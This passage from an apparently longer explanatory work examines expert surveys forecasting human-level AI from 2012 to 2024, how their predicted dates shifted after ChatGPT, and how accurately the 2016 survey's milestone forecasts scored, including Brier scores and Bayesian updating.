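A more basic problem with the method is that nobody has a scale for the distance to human ability, and experts in the same area can estimate it differently. Claire Cardie told Hanson in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way in 20 years, which implies another 80 years at that pace. Three years later, Henry Kautz estimated 10%, which implies another 180 years, although he had noticed progress speeding up. The survey also covered only machine learning researchers, so it left out areas such as knowledge representation that might matter for human-level AI.

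It is also strange to assume a steady pace when computing power grows exponentially. The median for Hanson's experts, counted from 2020, is another 372 years of progress. If computing power doubled every two years, it would double 186 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. If progress depends largely on computing power, either human-level AI needs an almost unimaginable amount of it, or an area that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years will need far less than another 380 years to cover the rest. This objection is weaker if the main obstacle is a shortage of ideas, because more computing power may not produce ideas any faster.

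AI Impacts points out that the survey's extrapolated date of 2056 is the same as the simple median for HLMI. The match is probably a coincidence rather than confirmation from a second method, because the extrapolated date depends heavily on how long the respondents had worked in their areas. Researchers who did not respond to the survey had been in the field longer on average, so a higher response rate would probably have produced a later extrapolated date.

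## Did the expected date of human-level AI move?

The date by which researchers expected human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, which suggests that the results of 2012 to 2017 hadn't convinced them it was closer than they had thought. In 2016 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. It moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in December 2024.

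### Surveys before and after 2016

Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject by 2022, and noted that the expected dates had moved later since 2016. The table lists eight surveys from 2012 onwards. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe the 2012 and 2017 surveys and report their own from 2018 in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers both rounds. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its main results.

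| Asked in | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Form of question | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Dates | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Dates or probabilities | 2061 |
| 2017 | 200 AI authors; 101 robotics authors and engineers | High-level machine intelligence | Dates | 2065; 2061 |
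| 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | Dates | 2043; 2068 |
| 2019 | 289 machine learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | Dates or probabilities | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | As in 2016 | Dates or probabilities | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | As in 2016 | Dates or probabilities | 2047 |
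| 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | As in 2016 | Dates or probabilities | 2042 |

The 2012 and 2016 surveys are hard to compare because they asked different people about different targets. The expected date seems to move two decades later between them, just as neural networks were taking over computer vision. But Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2012 survey, asked about an easier target, and more than 40% of their answers came from groups interested in artificial general intelligence, who gave the earliest dates. The gap is 16 years if the 2016 figure is 2056, the median among people who were asked for dates, as those in 2012 were.

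Changing the definition can easily produce a gap that large. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at random at three conferences and asked them about several targets. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing half of all paid tasks at a typical person's level within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. Raising the target from 90% to 99% therefore added 25 years to the forecast. Respondents also expected a single broadly capable system that could do 90% of tasks to arrive 7.5 years later than a collection of specialised systems that could do the same.

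The choice of respondents also affects the expected date. In Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, two groups of specialists gave 2065 and 2061, while 548 people who had read an online article about a poker program gave 2039. The surveys of 2012 and 2016 therefore can't show whether the advances between them changed anyone's mind.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the main professional association for AI researchers is even harder to compare. He asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, and had respondents choose from broad time periods, so his poll gives no 50% date. He presented the answers as evidence that experts did not consider such AI a threat. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell replied that researchers can expect a technology to be decades away and still worry about it.

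### The people who answered twice

To find out whether people had changed their minds, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match usable forecasts from 49 people to their earlier ones. All 49 saw the same definition and form of question both times. As far as the team knew, nobody had asked the same people again for their forecasts of AI progress before.

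Between 2016 and 2019, the date by which the group expected a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

With only 49 people who disagreed by decades, the 14-year shift is not statistically significant. One way to test such a shift is to shuffle the labels "2016" and "2019" among the answers many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If that happens more than 5% of the time, researchers usually treat the difference as possibly due to chance.

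This result doesn't show that views stayed the same, because the test could have missed a shift of several years in either direction. The 49 were also only 14% of the original respondents. People who had studied in Asia, who gave much earlier dates in 2016, made up 14% of those who replied the second time and 29% of those who didn't. Their lower response rate probably made the group's dates later in both years, but it doesn't explain why the date moved. Still, the comparison gives no sign that AlphaGo and the other successes of the period led these researchers to give earlier dates in 2019.

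Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group of authors from the same two conferences. The new group's 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 when the team analysed the 2016 answers in the same way. But the new group was asked about an easier target, which required machines to do only a little over 90% of economically relevant tasks. If people normally give earlier dates for easier targets, the nearly unchanged date suggests that researchers had, if anything, become more cautious. The inference is weak because it compares different people.

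The 2019 group was more optimistic about particular tasks. It gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for a 50% chance of meeting 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey required a milestone to be reached and announced rather than just be feasible. The date for a best-selling novel written by AI moved about 25 years earlier.

Yet respondents who gave early dates for individual tasks were not noticeably more likely to give an early date for human-level AI. Each person forecast only three tasks, so the team could have missed a weak connection. But if the connection really was weak, it would help explain why the successes of the mid-2010s had so little effect on the date researchers expected for human-level AI. A researcher can be astonished by a program that plays Go without knowing how much closer it brings AI to doing every task.

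### The change after 2022

The second round of the AI Impacts survey ran from June to August 2022, and the third in October 2023. Between the two rounds, the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested this change among people who had answered with dates, and found that chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in 10,000.

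The simple medians also show a large change since 2016. The 2023 medians come from Adamczewski's analysis.

| Question about machines doing every task | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
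| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

Counting from the year of each survey, the median date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2056 to 2043. For machines that can do every occupation, the median wait fell from 90 years to 70, which moved the date from 2106 to 2093, also 13 years earlier.

The obvious explanation for the change is the events between the two survey rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Prominent researchers signed two widely publicised letters about AI safety, and governments began to consider regulation. AI Impacts described the interval as "an eventful fourteen months". But AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they held their views, so the timing is the main evidence for this explanation.

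Respondents' expected wait for machines that can do everything fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Across the 32 individual tasks that both rounds asked about, however, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

One possible reason is that ChatGPT changed what researchers thought about generality. The best-known systems of the mid-2010s each did one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, could not caption a photograph. ChatGPT could attempt thousands of tasks without special training for each. A researcher who had thought generality was the main missing piece would then move the date for "every task" earlier, but would have no new reason to expect a robot to fold laundry sooner. The 2018 respondents evidently saw generality as an extra difficulty, because they expected a broadly capable system to arrive later than a collection of specialised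 ones.

Social pressure could also have influenced the forecasts. When well-known scientists such as Hinton said in 2023 that human-level AI might be close, an early date became easier to defend to colleagues. Such pressure affects survey answers less than public statements, but people also treat their colleagues' views as evidence.

Noticing faster progress does not seem to have been enough to make researchers predict earlier dates. In 2016, 67% of respondents said their own area had sped up during their career. That share was lower in 2022 (56%) and 2023 (60%), though the 2023 group expected human-level AI much sooner.

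The expected date kept moving earlier in the 2024 round, though more slowly, by five years in fourteen months. The expected wait was now 18 years, down from 45 in 2016.

### Could something other than new opinions explain the dates?

Changed definitions probably explain much of the difference between 2012 and 2016, but not the movement after 2022. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it has used almost identical questions in every round, apart from small updates to the task descriptions and some additions.

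Widening the survey can't account for the 13-year shift. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in 2023, but authors from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

The share of people who answered also fell, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This affects the expected date only if people who stop answering have different expectations from those who continue. The clearest known difference is between people who studied in different regions. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as invitees overall, and they still expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did. The 2023 date would therefore have been somewhat earlier if all groups had responded at the same rate.

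In 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected human-level AI 44 years sooner than those educated in North America. If that gap had persisted and the combined date moved in proportion to the mix of respondents, then roughly speaking, bringing the date forward by 13 years would have required the share educated in Asia to rise by about 30 percentage points and North America's share to fall by as much. Nothing in the results suggests a change of that size in fourteen months.

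Another bias may have grown over time. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If people at these companies expect faster progress than academics do, the 2042 date is later than a representative survey of the whole field would give.

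*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. This bias could make the date from every round too early, but it would explain the movement between rounds only if it had become much stronger after 2022.

A third possible explanation, that respondents say the same number of years out of habit, doesn't fit the answers. If they had kept saying 45 years, the expected date would have moved to 2067 in 2022 and 2069 in 2024. Instead, it barely moved until 2022 and then became much earlier. The 49 people who answered twice don't fit this explanation either, since repeating their earlier answer of 46 years would have given 2065, not 2076.

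Keeping almost the same date for six years is a small revision toward an earlier date. The 2016 group saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. Suppose that six of those ten percentage points covered the years before the 2022 survey. Human-level AI did not arrive in those years, so 94 points of probability remained, and the new 50% date is when the original curve reaches 6 + 94 ÷ 2 = 53%. The curve reaches 50% in 2061 and climbs by about one point a year around then, so it reaches 53% in about 2064. A group that had learned only that human-level AI had not yet arrived should have said 2064. The 2022 respondents said 2060, about four years earlier, which is still a small change after six years that included AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

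Habit may also have a smaller effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median forecast put human-level AI exactly 40 years away in 2016 and exactly 20 years away in 2023. Someone whose expectations gradually shorten may keep saying 40 until it feels clearly wrong, then jump to 30 or 20. Opinions could therefore have started to shift before 2022 without showing up fully in the answers, and ChatGPT may have led people to abandon their old number.

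The 2022 round and the 49 repeated forecasts suggest that most researchers did not change their forecasts much between 2016 and 2022. Because the later shift was so large and the questions were so similar, it cannot be explained only by a change in who answered.

### How much does the method of combining answers matter?

Averaging the years that respondents give, instead of the probabilities, would not produce a useful estimate, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

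Adamczewski compared the mean of the probabilities with their median. Suppose seven out of ten people put the chance for a certain year at 95% and three put it at 5%. The mean is 68%, but the median is 95%, because it ignores how far the minority is from everyone else. The median is typically higher than the mean for later years but lower for early years, as in the 2016 answers. The median therefore produces a steeper curve and a more confident forecast, but it crosses 50% in nearly the same year.

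Both methods also hide some kinds of disagreement. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person's estimate were ten times lower, at 0.1%, the mean would fall only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would fall further, taking the group's estimate from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use that method because many people's curves came so close to 0 or 100% that a single one could push the group's estimate to the same extreme.

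The choice of questions has a much larger effect. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and used the median:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling the answers moves the 50% date 26 years later, twice the size of the shift between 2022 and 2023. The 80% date is slightly earlier because the median curve is steeper, even though half of the pooled answers are about occupations.

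The trend is also less tidy once occupations are included:

| Asked in | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The original 2016 figure of 122 years implies 2138 instead of 2136, and Portfolio gives the 2022 date for tasks as 2059. Rounding may explain both differences.) Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks hardly changed, but the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Anyone who pooled the two would probably have concluded that researchers had become more pessimistic about the pace of AI. After 2022, both dates moved earlier, which makes the recent shift more convincing than if only one had moved.

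AI Impacts combined answers the same way in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the method can't explain the large change after 2022. The group planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, which may make the 2024 figure slightly less comparable. But his choice of curve and of mean or median barely affects the 50% date, so the new code is unlikely to explain the five-year shift.

Individuals also disagree widely, which none of these dates show. In the pooled 2023 data, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The group's 50% date can move by more than a decade while many members' views remain decades apart.

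### Polls since 2024

Two polls from 2026 used other definitions and gave very different dates. In October, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small, and people who believe AI has already reached this level may have been more likely to take part.

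The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, used a stricter standard, under which AI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected it around 2050 if it comes before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

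The panel also forecast when AI would reach a narrower milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037. In Walsh's 2017 survey, by contrast, non-specialists expected the fastest progress. The questions and samples differ too much to show that the public has become more sceptical, but specialists are clearly not always the more cautious group.

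## How accurate were the 2016 predictions ten years later?

By early 2023, AI had met about as many of the survey's 32 milestones as the respondents had expected. Two reviews published that year found the forecasts fairly accurate, though one gave reasons to think this was partly luck. The survey's ten-year window closed in mid-2026. Whether the ten-year probabilities were more accurate than assigning 50% to every milestone depends mostly on two mathematics milestones and the one for the video game Angry Birds.

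### Levermore's scores

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore judged whether any AI system had publicly met each milestone by February 2023. The table gives the survey's simple medians next to the verdicts. The two reviews agree on every milestone except the school essay.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within ten years | Met by early 2023? |
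|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen video | 5 | 70% | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 10 | 65% | Yes |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 10 | 60% | No |
| Assemble any Lego set | 10 | 57.5% | No |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | No |
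| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | No |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | Yes |
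| Answer factoid questions using the internet | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| Do phone banking as well as a person | 6 | 40% | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | 40% | No |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 | 40% | Yes |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 30% | No |
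| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | No |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 10 | 30% | Yes |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | No |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 8 | 25% | No |
| Play a random game like a novice after 10 minutes | 10 | 25% | No |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | Disputed |
| Translate an unknown language from one parallel text | 20 | 20% | No |
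| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | No |
| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of practice | 8.5 | 10% | No |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | No |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 50 | 5% | No |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 30 | 1% | No |

Levermore counted ten milestones as met and estimated that respondents had expected about nine. Because some verdicts were judgement calls, he gave a 90% chance that the true number met was between 7 and 15.

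He scored the forecasts using the answers of people who had given dates. Because "feasible" meant achievable within a year, he took the probability for five and a half years after the survey, which was a year before his review. He also rounded down, so if the 10% date had passed but the 50% date had not, he treated the forecast as 10%.

The Brier score squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it wasn't, and then takes the average. His verdicts produce this total:

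- Six milestones had a 10% chance and were met. Each adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 4.86.
- Seven had a 50% chance. Each adds 0.25 whatever happened, for a total of 1.75.
- The other nineteen were off by only 10 percentage points. Each adds 0.01, for a total of 0.19.

The sum is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the respondents, but it makes little difference. Interpolating linearly between the published points to estimate the probability at five and a half years gives about 0.22 instead.

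His original score was 0.19. Two days after publishing, he changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain a program's moves in a game. This left the number of milestones met at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score because the forecast was 50%, so the whole increase came from the milestone about explaining moves.

Levermore's revised version also tests whether respondents were too optimistic or too pessimistic. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long. With a factor of 1.2, the scores are 0.25 and 0.24. This is fair evidence that respondents weren't far wrong about the overall pace. The smaller differences mean little, since changing a single verdict had moved the score by 0.025.

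The forecasts were less accurate about which milestones AI would reach first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right number. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random gives an average score of about 0.27. Levermore got 0.31, which exaggerates the advantage of the real forecasts, because he shuffled them only once and the draw was unlucky. The respondents therefore had some idea of the order, but not a very good one. AI advanced faster than they predicted in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

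### Early, late and on time

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the year each milestone was met with the median 50% date. He found that six came earlier than expected and six later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The school essay milestone was met in 2023, the predicted year.

The six early milestones in Alexander's table are transcription, new views of a filmed scene, Python code, two kinds of question answering, and explaining game moves. Six milestones with dates of 2023 or earlier still hadn't been met, including phone banking, laundry and Angry Birds. Another three were met, but up to a year after their dates. Alexander's total of six late milestones probably treats those three as on time. If they count as late, six milestones were early and nine were late, which would make the respondents slightly too optimistic about the milestones that could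 be judged by then.

Nearly half of the milestones could not yet be judged, because fifteen had 50% dates of 2024 or later and were still unmet. Those with the most distant dates could only be met early or remain unresolved. If a program matched the best Putnam entrants in 2026, it would be 25 years ahead of the median date of 2051. A count made in 2023 could not include such errors.

Alexander adds that only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence interval, because they had given it a 90% chance of happening by 2022. The range between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% interval, so about one outcome in five should fall outside it. One miss is still a good result, though many of the intervals had years left.

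### What the 2022 respondents got wrong

Alexander became much less impressed when he looked at the 2022 round of the survey. It covered the same 32 tasks, but only 45 of its about 740 respondents had taken part before. By his count, nine milestones had been met earlier than this group expected and none later. Eight of the nine were met before the date by which the group had given them even a 10% chance.

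AI had already done some of these tasks when the 2022 survey went out. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker. Three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, yet respondents gave 2027 as the 50% date. They gave 2025 for grouping images and for writing simple Python code, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

Asking when something will become possible implies that it isn't possible yet, so respondents may have assumed that the task was harder than it looked. Alexander accepts that the question might have been an unfair trick, though a few respondents did answer zero. He therefore looks at five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The median respondents expected these to take between four and ten years.

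This is a better test but still a hard one, because researchers at universities could not have known what OpenAI was about to release. One of the five, learning to sort very long lists, is also a doubtful success for ChatGPT. The original question asked for a system that learns an efficient method and applies it to lists far longer than any in its training data, and Levermore based his own verdict on a specialised sorting program.

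More worryingly, the 2022 forecasts barely predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the order respondents expected and the actual order at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds first, in 2024.

### Were the 2016 respondents lucky?

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by choosing a number of years that sounds right, as in the old joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. A forecaster who uses "six years" to mean "hard but not impossible" would predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event happened in 2023, the forecaster would seem much more skilled in 2016 than in 2022, despite using the same rule both times.

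He tested this by measuring how far each milestone's date moved between the two surveys. The date would not change if respondents had a fixed year in mind and learned nothing new, and would be six years later in the second survey if they repeated the same number of years. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two. The mean was only about one year later, because three dates moved earlier, by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam and 14 for the best-seller.

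The tasks behind the median of three followed two different patterns. For eight tasks, the predicted date moved from 2026 to 2027, so the typical wait fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, almost as much as the six years that had passed. But respondents put beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes and sorting long lists five years away in both 2016 and 2022.

Half of the 32 median dates in the 2022 survey were exactly 2027, including those for laundry, Lego, the Putnam and poker, a milestone AI had already reached. "Five years" was much more likely a convenient answer for anything that seemed difficult but possible than a well-reasoned forecast for each task. This fits Alexander's explanation well and would also account for the weak correlation.

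On this account, the 2016 group did well because language models happened to arrive five to ten years later. The three large revisions show that habit is not the full explanation, since researchers had clearly changed their minds about mathematics and writing. But the two good results of early 2023 are weaker evidence of skill than they first appear, especially because ChatGPT alone accounted for about half of the successes.

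Experienced forecasters also seem to find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been more difficult.

### The question about Go

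People sometimes wrongly cite the 2016 survey as predicting that AI would not win at Go until the late 2020s. The survey began weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and its question about Go mentioned AlphaGo.

But the survey asked about winning at Go with no more practice than the best human players have had. According to the figures Grace and colleagues gave respondents, that meant learning from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo had played. The question concerned how efficiently machines learn, and both reviewers still judged the milestone unmet in 2023.

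A date in the late 2020s doesn't match the survey's main figures for this task either. The median date was around the end of 2024, the average forecast was about 2034, and respondents who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25% by 2036. A chart that labels the milestone just "Go" leaves out the condition that makes it difficult.

The 2022 respondents really did give future dates for a game that AI had already won, but the game was poker.

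### Scoring the ten-year probabilities

Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years. Levermore left these answers out because 2026 was still three years away. They can now be scored, but his and Alexander's verdicts settle only part of the result, because AI may now be able to do tasks that were marked "no" in 2023. Any task that AI could do in 2022 still counts as feasible in 2026.

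The next table shows how much each of ten milestones adds to the total if AI has met it and if AI has missed it. A milestone with a predicted chance of 5% adds (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 if AI has met it. One with a predicted chance of 90% adds 0.9² = 0.81 if AI has missed it.

| Milestone | Chance given | Adds if met | Adds if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Publishable theorems | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
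| Go with human practice | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| School history essay | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Top 40 song | 27.5% | 0.5256 | 0.0756 |
| 5 km robot race | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Simple Python code | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Folding laundry | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| StarCraft from screen video | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Angry Birds | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Rodney Brooks's account of slow progress with robotic hands suggests that robots still struggle to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Whether that milestone was met changes the total by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for each of the two mathematics milestones.

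The score for all 32 milestones could range from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on what AI has achieved since 2023. Each row of the next table keeps the milestones counted as met in the row above, adds more, and treats the rest as missed.

| Milestones counted as met | Number met | Total | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's ten | 10 | 6.46 | 0.202 |
| And the school essay | 11 | 6.96 | 0.218 |
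| And the Putnam | 12 | 7.86 | 0.246 |
| And publishable theorems | 13 | 8.76 | 0.274 |
| And Angry Birds | 14 | 7.96 | 0.249 |

The first row is out of date, because Levermore himself later thought that GPT-4 could write the essay. The 2023 verdicts are least reliable for mathematics, where AI has improved greatly since. If a system has matched the best Putnam entrants, the forecasts are about as good as saying 50% every time. If AI can also routinely prove publishable theorems, the forecasts are worse than that, unless Angry Birds counts as feasible too.

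If AI has met both mathematics milestones and nothing else on the list since the reviews, the total would be 13. The respondents' ten-year probabilities add up to 12.9, so they would have predicted the total almost exactly while being wrong about many of the tasks. The 13 would include two tasks they considered almost impossible and exclude the one they were surest of. An accurate total can therefore accompany a poor score on the individual predictions.

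The respondents who gave dates predicted faster progress. Their answers imply about 18 successes within ten years, again assuming straight lines between the points. For that forecast to be right, at least seven more milestones besides the essay would have had to be met between early 2023 and mid-2026. The wording of the question therefore affects whether the typical researcher of 2016 looks too cautious or too optimistic.

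The medians AI Impacts published also come from very few people. Only 24 answered the StarCraft question, and about half of them gave probabilities. A median of a dozen answers could easily have been 50% or 80% instead of 70%.

Later forecasts for the theorems were less extreme but still distant. In 2016, the average of the fitted curves gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by around 2060. Grace and colleagues report that the expected wait in the 2023 survey was 22 years, or until 2045. If AI meets the milestone in the 2020s, researchers will have been at least 15 years too cautious, even after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

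### Disputed verdicts

Several verdicts depend on how literally one reads the question. Under the Python milestone, the system would be given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models learn from huge collections of code that include standard sorting programs, so a strict reader could say that they had been given far more. The ten-year score is the same either way, because the forecast was 50%. For translation, the reviewers said no, but a reader who tested ChatGPT might reasonably say yes. That forecast was also 50%, so the verdict doesn't affect the score. Nine of the 32 milestones have a ten-year forecast of exactly 50%.

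Other disputes do change the score. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft players, but it did not reliably beat the very best players, and it received data from the game instead of working from the screen image. DeepMind had also limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to make the contest fairer. Someone who thinks an unrestricted version would have won can call the milestone feasible, which lowers the total by 0.4.

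Counting "explaining a program's moves" as a "yes" is generous, because a language model can give a convincing explanation of another program's chess move that doesn't reflect how that program chose it. However, the question required only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a convincing story may be enough. Changing this verdict to "no" would lower the ten-year total by 0.4.

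The evidence on the essay milestone was mixed in early 2023. A teacher gave two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or lower. Levermore asked for an essay on the survey's example, the effect of whaling on the industrial revolution. A friend who teaches history gave it 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for a British pupil of 14 to 16 but not a high grade. Alexander counted the milestone as met. Levermore and Alexander were judging nearly the same technology and differed mainly over what counts as a high grade.

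The definition of "feasible" is the biggest problem, because a milestone could count even if nobody had met it. Levermore counted only public successes and admitted that this probably made his total too low. The clearest example is Angry Birds. Readers of his review pointed out that the game suits machine learning well, since each shot has a clear result, and that the leading laboratories had probably lost interest in it. If they are right, the 90% forecast was good, and it received a penalty of 0.81 because the laboratories didn't try.

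Under the same definition, some of the ten-year predictions will take longer to judge. A laboratory that meets a milestone in early 2027 may well have been within a year of it in mid-2026, when the window closed. Someone would have to determine whether the laboratory could have started then with the methods available or needed a later discovery.

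## How should a forecaster respond to faster progress than expected?

When AI passes a milestone years early, a forecaster has to decide how much to change their other predictions. They can use probability theory to calculate this exactly if they have already estimated how likely the milestone was under slow progress and under fast progress. Real cases are harder because people disagree about which results to count, how far a surprise on one task applies to others, and whether to wait for clearer evidence. In forecasting contests held since 2021, entrants badly underestimated language models in 2022, but the typical forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly close.

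### Counting the misses

Suppose that AI progress is either slow or fast, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. If progress is slow, AI has a 10% chance of reaching a certain kind of milestone within two years. If progress is fast, the chance is 40%. AI then reaches one of these milestones within the two years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing this evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

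chance of fast progress = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80%

Now suppose the forecaster had been following 20 such milestones, and AI reached only two. Each success is four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress (0.4 ÷ 0.1). Each miss is only two-thirds as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The full record multiplies the odds of fast progress by

4² × (2/3)¹⁸ ≈ 0.011

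This favours slow progress by about 92 to 1, so the chance of fast progress falls from 50% to about 1%. One success outweighs three misses but not four. With 20 milestones, AI would have to reach at least five for the record to favour fast progress.

How the forecaster heard about the success also matters. If a journalist looks through all 20 milestones and writes about one that AI reached, a reader learns only that there was at least one success. The chance of that is 88% under slow progress and almost 100% under fast progress, so the article should raise the reader's probability of fast progress from 50% to just 53%. A list of milestones written in advance avoids this problem. The 2016 survey had such a list, and by early 2023 AI had reached about as many of its milestones as respondents had expected. Someone who remembered only the language milestones would have thought the respondents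 far too cautious.

The calculation assumes that the milestones are independent once the pace of progress is known. If they came in ten pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the same record would favour slow progress by only about 10 to 1. The calculation also assumes that a single pace applies to every milestone, although AI can advance quickly in language and slowly in robotics.

### How far one surprise applies to other tasks

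An early success can mean that AI methods are better than people thought, or that the task was easier. Only the first is a reason to change forecasts for other tasks. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Some people had expected that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards general intelligence. Deep Blue did it in 1997 with techniques that were hard to use for anything else, so in his view people mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo impressed him more because DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go.

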